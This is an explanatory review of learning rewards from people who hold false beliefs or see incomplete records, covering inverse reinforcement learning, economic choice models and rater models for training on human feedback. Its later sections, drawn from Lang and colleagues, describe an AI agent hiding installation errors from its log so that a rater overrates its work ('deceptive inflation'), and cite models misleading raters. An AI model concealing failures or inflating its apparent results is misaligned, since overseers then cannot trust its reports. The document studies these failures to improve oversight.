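Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, along with their biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the learner knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so it only has to separate the planner from the reward function.

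A learner can't infer both from behaviour alone, because every reward function fits the behaviour it saw. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can ignore rewards there too. Using a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the robot at least half the largest possible regret, measured against the best policy for that reward function.

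A planner that ignores rewards sounds like a contrived explanation, so the learner might do better by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They found three useless explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and behaves this way regardless.
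- Each action the person takes is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, and the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Each action the person takes is worth −1 and every other action is worth 0, and the person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function has to reproduce the behaviour.

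Even the correct explanation has an alternative that is almost as simple and predicts the same behaviour. The alternative reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it again before choosing, which adds only a line or two to the program. The walker could be someone who dislikes falling and is fairly good at avoiding it, or someone who wants to fall and is very bad at doing so.

These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complicated than the three useless ones. Their main evidence is how much detail an accurate planner would need. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger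 for chocolate than for wine. Even without this conjecture, the argument about reversed signs shows that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

### What kind of information helps

The learner therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

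They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each explains the call when combined with the right belief.

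If Alice had seen Bob's cards before she called, her choice would show whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob to win, because an observer would know what she believed about the cards. The observer would still have to assume that she understands the rules and is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. She wants the money if she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, and she wants Bob to win if she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls when it is low. For a human Alice, this would require knowing which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

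### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy and colleagues first have the person do tasks whose rewards the learner knows. The learner uses the person's behavior in those tasks to infer what they believe about the dynamics, and then uses these beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

Suppose the learner knows the walker's penalty is 100 for a fall and 3 for the detour. If β = 1 and the walker crosses 88% of the time, the walker puts the chance of a fall at 1%. The next day the walker carries a box of eggs and crosses only half the time, so crossing and the detour must now seem equally bad. If E is the penalty for breaking the eggs, then 0.01 × (100 + E) = 3, and E is 200. A learner that used the real chance of 30% would solve 0.3 × (100 + E) = 3, get E = −90, and conclude that the walker enjoys breaking eggs.

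For tasks with many steps, the 2018 method works as follows.

1. Record the person's actions in several tasks with known rewards.
2. Give each task its own table or neural network for Q, the long-run value of each action, and give all the tasks a single shared model of the believed dynamics, p̂.
3. Adjust Q and p̂ together to minimise the cost below.
4. Keep p̂ fixed and run ordinary IRL on new tasks, using p̂ where the soft Bellman equation would otherwise have the real dynamics.

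The cost is

−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ [Q(s, a) − Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)(r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))]²

The first term is small when Q makes the recorded actions likely. The second is small when Q agrees with the known rewards and the believed dynamics, and ρ sets how much that agreement matters. The learner can't simply fit p̂ to a record of what happened after each action, because the record shows the real consequences rather than the ones the person expected.

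One training task leaves too many possible beliefs about what the buttons do, and each further task with a different target rules out more of them. Suppose a user is steering towards a target in the top corner of a grid and presses "left". The learner can explain this by assuming the user thinks "left" leads straight to the target, and it could explain any other button the same way. If the target then moves to the bottom corner and the user presses "right" from the same square, the learner gets information about a second button. If the user presses "left" again, they can't have expected it to lead straight to the target in both tasks.

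Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs, with what they call an *action-intent prior*. It assumes that a person who takes action a expects the result that some real action a* would have:

p̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a*) f(a* | s, a)

Here p is the real dynamics, the sum runs over the real actions, and f(a* | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s means to take a*. In a 7-by-7 grid with four buttons, a full table of beliefs has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, since each button in each square might lead to any square. The table for f has 49 × 4 × 4 = 784 entries. However, f cannot represent a belief that an action does something no real action can do, so it would not suit someone who thinks they can walk through a locked door.

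### The gridworld tests

The researchers tested the method on simulated users in a grid, with 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. The users wanted to reach a target but were wrong about what the buttons did. One user had the same mistaken belief in every square, while another's mistaken beliefs varied from square to square.

The learner estimated the users' beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. The action-intent prior helped when the user's mistake was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the mistake differed from square to square.

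The researchers then tested whether using the learned beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate, but only for the user who had the same wrong idea everywhere. They planned a route with each inferred reward function and measured how much true reward the route earned. IRL failed to learn the rewards when it assumed the user knew what the buttons did, but recovered them accurately when it used the learned beliefs.

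A third learner, which estimated the rewards and the beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Unlike the third learner, the two-step learner trained on tasks with known rewards, so its better performance may be due more to that information than to its algorithm. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that finding the correct beliefs is then usually too difficult.

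### What the Lunar Lander study tested

The 12 people who played Lunar Lander in 2018 had to land at one of nine sites, which gave the learner nine tasks with known rewards. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, and the researchers varied which came first. The learner compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which the players' actions made the most sense.

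When a player fired a thruster, the program used its learned model of the player's beliefs about the physics to predict how the player expected the spacecraft to move. It then fired whichever thrusters would come closest to producing that movement under the real physics. The program did not need information about where the player was trying to land to help in this way.

Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both). They averaged 84 actions a minute, compared with 18 without it, which let them steady the craft by switching quickly between thrusters. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

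This study tested assistance and did not try to recover the players' reward functions. Reddy and colleagues recovered rewards only from simulated users, whose false beliefs the researchers had chosen. The players' success is indirect evidence that the learned physics matched what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft might be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity.

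The method also relies on the players wanting what the researchers assumed. The game's reward function penalised speed and tilt as well as crashing. If a player had enjoyed going fast, the learner would have had to attribute the resulting behaviour to a mistaken belief about physics. In the egg example, suppose the learner assumes the walker's penalty for a fall is 50 when it is really 100. It then infers that the walker puts the chance of a fall at 2%, and that the penalty for breaking the eggs is 100 instead of 200.

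Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, which they consider reasonable for someone who has had some practice but still finds the controls unintuitive. The assumption fails for people who are still learning. Suppose the walker doesn't care about the eggs but slipped on the way home and now puts the chance of a fall at 3% instead of 1%. Crossing then has an expected penalty of 3, so they cross half the time, just as they would if they still put the chance at 1% and valued the eggs at 200. A learner that relies on an estimate of their beliefs from before the slip will wrongly infer that they care about the eggs.

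### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

A person's rewards are not always known, and several methods try to estimate both rewards and beliefs from the same behaviour. These methods have to make up for the missing information in some other way.

In 2016, Herman and colleagues published a method called *simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics*. It uses people's actions as extra evidence about how the world works, which helps when the learner has seen few transitions. However, Reddy and colleagues point out that its algorithm and experiments require the person's beliefs to match the real dynamics, so it can't be used to detect mistaken beliefs.

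Inverse rational control allows for false beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) tests it on a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A "firefly" appears briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the animal has to steer to where it was. The animal can't see its own position and has to estimate it from a noisy sense of its speed.

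The researchers describe the task with equations that have a limited set of unknown numbers for the animal's rewards, its beliefs about the physics, and the noise in its senses. They first train a neural network to act optimally for any values of these numbers. They then search for the values that make the recorded behaviour most likely, averaging over what the animal might have sensed. In a test on a simulated animal, with 500 fireflies and 5 to 15 recorded steps for each, the method closely recovered the true values.

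This method must be given the correct equations for the task and the true values of the physical quantities in them. It also assumes that the animal acts optimally given its beliefs, as the simulated one did. Kwon and colleagues did not test it on real animals in this study. Success also depends on the task. If the equations contained only a chance of falling and a penalty for it, as in the pond example, no amount of data could separate the two.

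Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an assumption about how accurate the person's beliefs are. Their learner looks for the rewards and beliefs that maximise

Σ log P(a | s) + λ Σ log p̂(s′ | s, a)

Both sums run over the recorded steps. The first term measures how well the model fits the person's actions. The second measures how well the person's inferred beliefs would have predicted what happened, and a larger λ means more confidence that the person understood the world.

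One experiment used three values of λ in a 5-by-5 grid, with 100 demonstrations by an expert who walked from the bottom left corner to the goal in the top right. With λ = 0.001, the learner inferred that the expert believed diagonal moves were possible, though the grid didn't allow them. Most of these moves pointed towards the goal. The learner also gave high rewards to squares far from the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, it inferred fewer of these false beliefs, and the high rewards were close to the goal.

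The learner made this mistake because an action can look attractive for two reasons. It may lead to a state with a high reward, or the person may be too optimistic about where it leads. Without a strong second term, the learner can explain the action either way. Wei and colleagues say that the lowest setting corresponds roughly to the 2016 method with little or no assumption about accuracy.

A high λ helped here because the expert understood the grid, but it would not help with the walker. Every combination in which the believed chance of a fall times the penalty equals 1 fits the walker's actions equally well, so the learner's choice among them depends on the second term. That term is highest when the believed chance matches the recorded rate of falls, about 30%. Any λ above zero therefore brings the learner back to a penalty of 3.33, unless it has other information about how much the walker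 minds falling.

Wei and colleagues also tested their two algorithms on three simulated robots, using three datasets for each robot and ten expert demonstrations. Their algorithms scored highest in six of the nine cases. The scores measured how well the robot performed, not how accurately the learner had inferred rewards or beliefs. The researchers left the question of what to assume about people with biased beliefs to future work.

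| Method | What the learner must know or assume | Can it find false beliefs? | Evidence that it recovers rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues (2018) | Rewards in several training tasks, and the real dynamics | Yes | Simulated users in a grid |
| Herman and colleagues (2016) | That the person's beliefs are correct | No | Not tested with false beliefs |
| Kwon and colleagues (2020) | The equations for the task and their real physical values | Yes | One simulated animal task |
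| Wei and colleagues (2023) | Roughly how accurate the person's beliefs are | In principle | A grid with an expert whose beliefs were correct |

### What economists hold fixed

Economists find the same obstacle by counting unknowns. In a 7-by-7 grid with four actions, the person's behaviour provides three independent probabilities for each square, or 147 numbers. The learner has to infer 196 rewards (one for each action in each square), 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 believed transition probabilities, and the discount factor. No method can determine these 9,605 unknowns from 147 numbers.

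Rawat and Rust write that researchers usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming a value for the discount factor and assuming rational expectations. The second assumption lets them estimate the transition probabilities from records of what happened and treat those as the person's beliefs. That still leaves 196 unknown rewards and only 147 numbers to infer them from. The difference of 49 is one number per square, the same freedom that potential shaping uses.

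To remove it, researchers can assume a formula for the reward with only a few unknown weights, or they can choose an *anchor action* in each state whose reward they already know. With an anchor in each square, there are 147 unknown rewards left, and the behaviour determines them exactly. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Use the anchor's reward, and how often people choose it, to calculate its long-run value Q in every state.
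2. Add the differences in Q between the anchor and the other actions, which follow from how often people choose each one.
3. Subtract the discounted value of the states each action leads to. What remains is the reward.

Rawat and Rust give an example from a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping and everything after it to zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an instalment from how much they looked forward to the next one.

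Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor assumption is "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. But research from 2021 and 2026 that they cite shows that some predictions about how people would behave under new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits, so they can be right even when the inferred rewards are wrong.

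Economists can also fix the rewards and estimate the beliefs, which is also what Reddy and colleagues do in their first step. In the study of tennis serves, the researchers assumed that servers want to win, but they also had to restrict the form that the servers' beliefs could take.

The learner can also use what the person says they expect. If the walker says that the chance of a fall is 1%, the learner can use that number instead of the true chance and infer a penalty of 100. This gives a poor estimate when the reported chance differs from the one the person acts on. If the walker says 2% but acts on 1%, the inferred penalty is only 50. For rare events, a difference of one percentage point can halve or double the inferred penalty. People may also find it hard to describe the beliefs they use to control a machine.

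### Learning rewards without modelling beliefs

A learner that only needs the reward function may not have to infer the person's beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes training a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards.

For each training task, the network receives recordings of people's behaviour and a separate set of states with their rewards. One part of the network turns the recordings into a short numerical summary of the task, and a second part uses this summary to predict the reward in any given state. Training reduces the average squared error of these predictions. The designer never specifies how people plan or what they believe. The recordings can include gestures as well as attempts at the task.

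The researchers proved that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, this method gives the best possible average prediction from the behaviour. It scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark for learning from flawed behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were arbitrarily bad. The arm needed an exceptionally accurate reward function to learn to pick up an object and put it elsewhere.

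The prediction that is best on average can still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose half the people who cross the pond in the training data have a penalty for falling of 100 and think the ice is safe, while the other half have a penalty of 3.33 and know how slippery it is. The network will predict a penalty of about 52 for anyone who crosses, which is wrong for both groups. But for a robot with that reward function, the expected penalty for crossing is about 15, so it takes the detour and the error doesn't harm the people who mind falling.

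The network's predictions hold only for people who behave like those in the training data. If all the training examples came from locals who know the ice, the network would learn that people who cross hardly mind falling. If a tourist then crossed because they thought the ice was safe, the network would predict a penalty of 3.33 for them too, and the robot would cross.

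## When do pairwise comparisons still depend on unseen options and beliefs?

When someone compares two finished trajectories and can see everything that happened in them, the learner knows the options and doesn't need to know what the person would have predicted. Many real comparisons don't meet these conditions, so the learner can record the pair correctly and still misinterpret the answer. People may compare the displayed options with something they have at home, see only pairs that suit their tastes, judge a clip by how they expect it to end, or miss facts that the display leaves out.

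### Options outside the pair

Economists use *stated-preference surveys* to ask people about products they can't buy yet. Many of these surveys allow the answer "buy nothing". But someone who chooses it in a survey about peanuts may be planning to buy their usual brand instead.

Suppose a new pack is worth 2 to a shopper, their usual pack is worth 3, and going without peanuts is worth 0. With β = 1, they choose the new pack over "buy nothing" with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(3)) = 0.27. A researcher who assumes "buy nothing" means going without peanuts infers that the new pack is worth −1, which is worse than having no peanuts. This estimate still predicts sales correctly in shops that also stock the usual brand. In a shop that doesn't, the researcher expects 27% of such shoppers to buy the new pack, but 88% would.

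Varying the price at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the shoppers have a usual pack worth 3 and the other half have none, and the new pack is worth 3 at a low price and 1 at a high price. Across both groups, 73% choose it at the low price and 43% at the high price. A researcher who assumes that "buy nothing" is worth 0 to everyone would infer that the price rise lowers the pack's value by 1.28, when it actually lowers it by 2.

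DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz (2009), in *The Effect of Consumers’ Real-World Choice Sets*, developed a model that accounts for real-world substitutes. The researcher has to know which substitutes exist, but not which one each person likes best. After comparing rival models on survey data, they concluded that ignoring these substitutes can leave welfare estimates "noticeably biased". They also developed a test for this mistake in *Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*.

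In the Boltzmann model, a forced choice between two new products avoids the problem because the value of the usual pack doesn't affect the odds between them. If the survey asks people to choose between the new pack at the low price and the same pack at the high price, both groups take the cheaper one 88% of the time, which gives the true difference of 2. But a forced choice doesn't show whether the person wants either option. People choose a pack worth 3 over one worth 1 exactly as often as they choose a pack worth −5 over one worth −7. A researcher who needs to know this can name the outside option, for example by asking "this pack, or the one you usually buy?"

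People may also disbelieve the description of a displayed option. *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research* examines a survey about programmes that reduce people's health risks, and finds a potential bias when respondents assume that a programme would work differently for them. For instance, someone whose parents both lived to 95 may think a programme would help them less than described. The researcher then has the right choice set but the wrong grounding function.

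### Who sees which pair

Suppose a chat service has 100 users who program and 100 who don't. Programmers prefer an answer with code to one in plain prose nine times out of ten, and the other users prefer prose nine times out of ten, so users overall are evenly split. But the service shows this pair to every programmer and to only 10 of the others. Of the 110 choices it collects, 91 favour code, so the learner estimates that users prefer code 83% of the time.

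This is the choice-set confounding that affected the restaurant menus earlier. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, by Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, shows that it can also make an irrelevant option seem to change people's tastes. In the paper's example, three quarters of people are dog people, who choose a dog over a cat 75% of the time. The rest are cat people, who do the opposite, and nobody chooses a fish. Dog people usually see a menu of cat, dog and fish, while cat people usually see only cat and dog.

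| Menu | Share of dog people among those who see it | Observed share choosing a dog | Share if everyone saw this menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 90% | 70% | 62.5% |

The fish appears to make dogs more attractive, but it only marks the menu that dog people tend to see.

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops, which other researchers had often used to test models in which the available options change people's tastes. The people who prepared the data had inferred each traveller's options from their circumstances, counting driving only if the person had a licence and the household had a car, and walking only if the trip was under four miles. Models that let the available options affect tastes fitted much better at first, but the improvement was no longer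 significant once the models included information about the travellers (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

One correction is to weight each answer by the inverse of the probability that this person would see this menu. In the chat example, each answer from a non-programmer then counts ten times. Code gets 90 votes from programmers and 10 from the others, out of 200, which gives the correct 50%. This works only if the learner has data on everything about a user that affected both what they saw and what they like, and if everyone had some chance of seeing every menu. If the service never showed this pair to non-programmers, no weighting could recover their preferences.

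The learner can instead give the reward model information about each person, so that programmers and other users can have different rewards. This information must capture people's tastes, and may be harder to get than information about how the service picked the menus. Combining the two corrections protects against a failure of either one, but makes the estimates noisier.

When the researchers applied the weighting to hotel bookings on Expedia, they estimated that high prices put customers off much less. They think the site tends to show people hotels that suit them, and people then pick the cheapest, which makes them seem to care more about price than they do. The researchers had no bookings from randomly chosen menus to check the corrected model against.

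One study used data from an online shop that recorded only what its customers viewed and bought. It grouped customers by the items they had viewed and fitted a separate model to each group. This explained purchases better than a standard model that grouped customers by what they bought. The method can't predict the choices of new customers, because it needs data on what they viewed.

A designer who controls the questions can avoid most of this by deciding at random who sees which pair.

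### Clips that stop before the end

People who train robots often compare short clips instead of whole trajectories. The usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip, a sum called the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible actions. Elsewhere, regret means what a learner loses by acting on a wrong inference.

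If each action has only one possible result, then

regret of a clip = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from that state. Both models use the Boltzmann formula, one with partial return as the value of a clip and the other with minus the regret.

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the second, the car is about to crash but swerves and only scrapes the wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −1, and that the car in the first clip can no longer stop.

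| Clip | Best possible from the start | Reward in the clip | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Swerves and scrapes the wall | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 73% of the time, because it contains no scrape. The regret model predicts that they will almost always prefer the second.

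V depends on what can happen next, so the rater's beliefs about the dynamics matter again. Suppose the rater wrongly thinks that the brakes could stop either car in time. To them, the first clip has a regret of 0, because the driver can still brake. The second has a regret of 1, because the driver could have braked and avoided the scrape. They therefore prefer the first clip 73% of the time. If the learner uses the regret model with the correct, weak brakes and attributes the same belief to the rater, it can fit this preference only by inferring that a crash carries no penalty.

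Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people who had learned to drive a van around a grid in a delivery game. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, with smaller amounts for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and after the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to each answer) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model therefore typically gave a probability of 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for a coin toss, so neither model predicted individual answers well.

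Even when the difference in partial return was held constant, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which is clearer evidence that they looked beyond the clip. Both models led to near-optimal driving when the learner had plenty of answers, but with few answers the regret model did so more often. The participants had just learned the rules, so the study does not show how people judge clips when they are wrong about the dynamics.

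*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner treats how far each action falls short of the best one as that action's reward. In the car example, it would give −100 to driving towards the wall, although the car has not hit anything yet. That number includes the rater's forecast of a crash. The forecast, along with any error in it, stays in the reward function even if an engineer later fits better brakes.

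The partial-return and regret models predict the same preferences between finished trajectories if both trajectories start in the same state and chance plays no role. When chance matters, their predictions can differ. If one person buys a lottery ticket and wins while another sensibly keeps their money, the partial-return model predicts that raters will prefer the winner's trajectory, and the regret model predicts that they will prefer the other person's. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface. A designer could therefore state explicitly whether raters should pick the better outcome or the better decision.

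Comparisons between clips of equal length also don't determine the zero point of the reward if people judge by partial return. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes none of the comparisons, but the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

### Facts the rater cannot see

A rater may also judge a finished trajectory from an incomplete record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the learner ignores this. In its model, the rater sees some of what happened, considers what else might have happened, and prefers the trajectory with the higher expected reward. A standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater, and training then favours policies that look good.

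In one of their examples, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, CUDA. The rater reads only the log. The agent can record any error in the log or use a command that hides it. The driver adds 1 to the reward, CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure lowers the reward further. Suppose hiding it subtracts another 3 and the attempt succeeds half the time.

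If only the driver appears in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. A trusting rater might put the chance of a hidden failure at 25%, and so value the log at 0.25 × (−7) + 0.75 × 1 = −1. The same rater would value a log that shows the failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore improves the rater's estimate, even though it lowers the actual value from −4 to −7.

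| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average reward | Average reward the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA and records errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 2 | 5 |

Training on this rater's answers favours hiding errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to the rater and leads the rater to overestimate its results by more on average. The agent does not have to intend to deceive, because training rewards the behaviour either way.

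A suspicious rater can cause a different problem, called *overjustification*. A policy shows it if it earns less true reward than the best policy, but the rater underestimates its results by less. Suppose the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 75%, and CUDA installs successfully 20% of the time. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 but looks worth −5 because the rater suspects a hidden failure. Trying CUDA and recording errors is worth −1 and looks worth −1, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. In another example, the agent prints a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that it has done the work.

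Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training picks a policy that looks best but isn't, over a best policy that doesn't look best. The reason is that

apparent reward = true reward + average overestimation − average underestimation

If the chosen policy has a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward, either overestimation has increased or underestimation has decreased. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

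### Correcting for what the rater believed

If the learner knows what the rater believed, it can interpret each answer in terms of the trajectory the rater had in mind. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater on four versions of their software examples. The standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three cases. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the answers had not fully determined the reward.

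In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the rater's answers can't show how they would value each kind of success, however many comparisons they make. If the answers determine the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

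*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of a few features, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. For code, these features might be whether it is valid, is simple, has a syntax error, or has a security flaw. The rater's score is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they care about it.

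Suppose a learner is given that valid code is worth 1 to a rater, and the rater scores a valid piece of code 1 because they miss its security flaw. If this is the only flawed code they see, their scores contain no information about how they feel about flaws, so even a reward function that favours flaws fits the data. Now suppose they notice the flaw in another valid piece and score it −4. A learner that is told which flaw the rater noticed infers that a flaw is worth −5, and can correct the first score to −4. A learner that assumes the rater noticed both flaws has to fit scores of 1 and −4 to the same features, and its best compromise is to value a flaw at −2.5.

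Lang and Forré also prove that the learner doesn't need an exact model of the rater's beliefs. A more flexible model is enough if it can represent every combination of true rewards and scores that the exact model allows, and if the scores still single out one answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but don't test this.

### When the learner is missing facts

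The learner can also misinterpret the record even when the rater has made no mistake. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that observes only surface signals, such as a user's words and clicks, and has to estimate the hidden state behind them. For a chatbot, this state might include the user's goals and beliefs. The learner estimates the state with an imperfect model of how it changes and what signals it produces, then uses the estimate to interpret people's preferences.

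Each step can add a new error to the estimate. Zolnouri and Cayci proved that, for a fixed sequence of actions,

expected error after t steps ≤ (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α) × c

where c depends on how wrong the learner's model is, and

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next states that two states can lead to under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the signals that two states produce. Both run from 0 to 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the error is at most 2c. If κ_P falls to 0.5, α is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies, because it requires α < 1.

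The guarantee therefore requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. If a user's goal stays the same throughout a conversation, two states with different goals never lead to the same next state, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1.

Zolnouri and Cayci also bound the resulting error in the reward. One part of the bound shrinks as raters make more comparisons, but the part that comes from the learner's imperfect model does not. Giving raters a fuller record would not fix this error, because the learner, not the rater, lacks information.

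### Rating two answers from a language model

All of these problems can arise when a person chooses between two chatbot answers. The theory from 2025 and 2026 shows how they could distort training, but not how common they are.

Outside options matter if the rater can reject both answers. One rater may compare them with what a different chatbot would have written, and another with having no answer. Forcing a choice removes this difference but also hides cases where both answers are bad. An interface can avoid both problems by making the rater choose an answer and then asking whether it is better than a displayed reference answer.

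Changing how the answers look on the screen doesn't reduce confounding, because users write their own questions and so influence which answers they see. The developer has to change who sees which pair, for example by giving the same questions to randomly chosen raters.

When raters compare single replies, their preferences may depend on how they expect the conversation to continue. For example, one reply might ask the user a question while the other guesses what they meant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 result that the main method for training language models on human feedback can be derived from either the partial-return or the regret model. Using that method therefore doesn't establish which of the two models the raters were following. Showing raters complete conversations would remove much of the guesswork, as long as the later turns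 are realistic.

Showing raters more information only partly solves the problem of hidden facts. Lang and colleagues point out that users rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read. A developer could display those pages, the commands the system ran and any errors. But raters may lack the time to read them, or the skill to spot a security flaw in code they can see in full. Lang and Forré cite 2024 experiments in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers to questions and programming tasks. To help such raters, a developer could run the code and show the test results, or have an expert check it.
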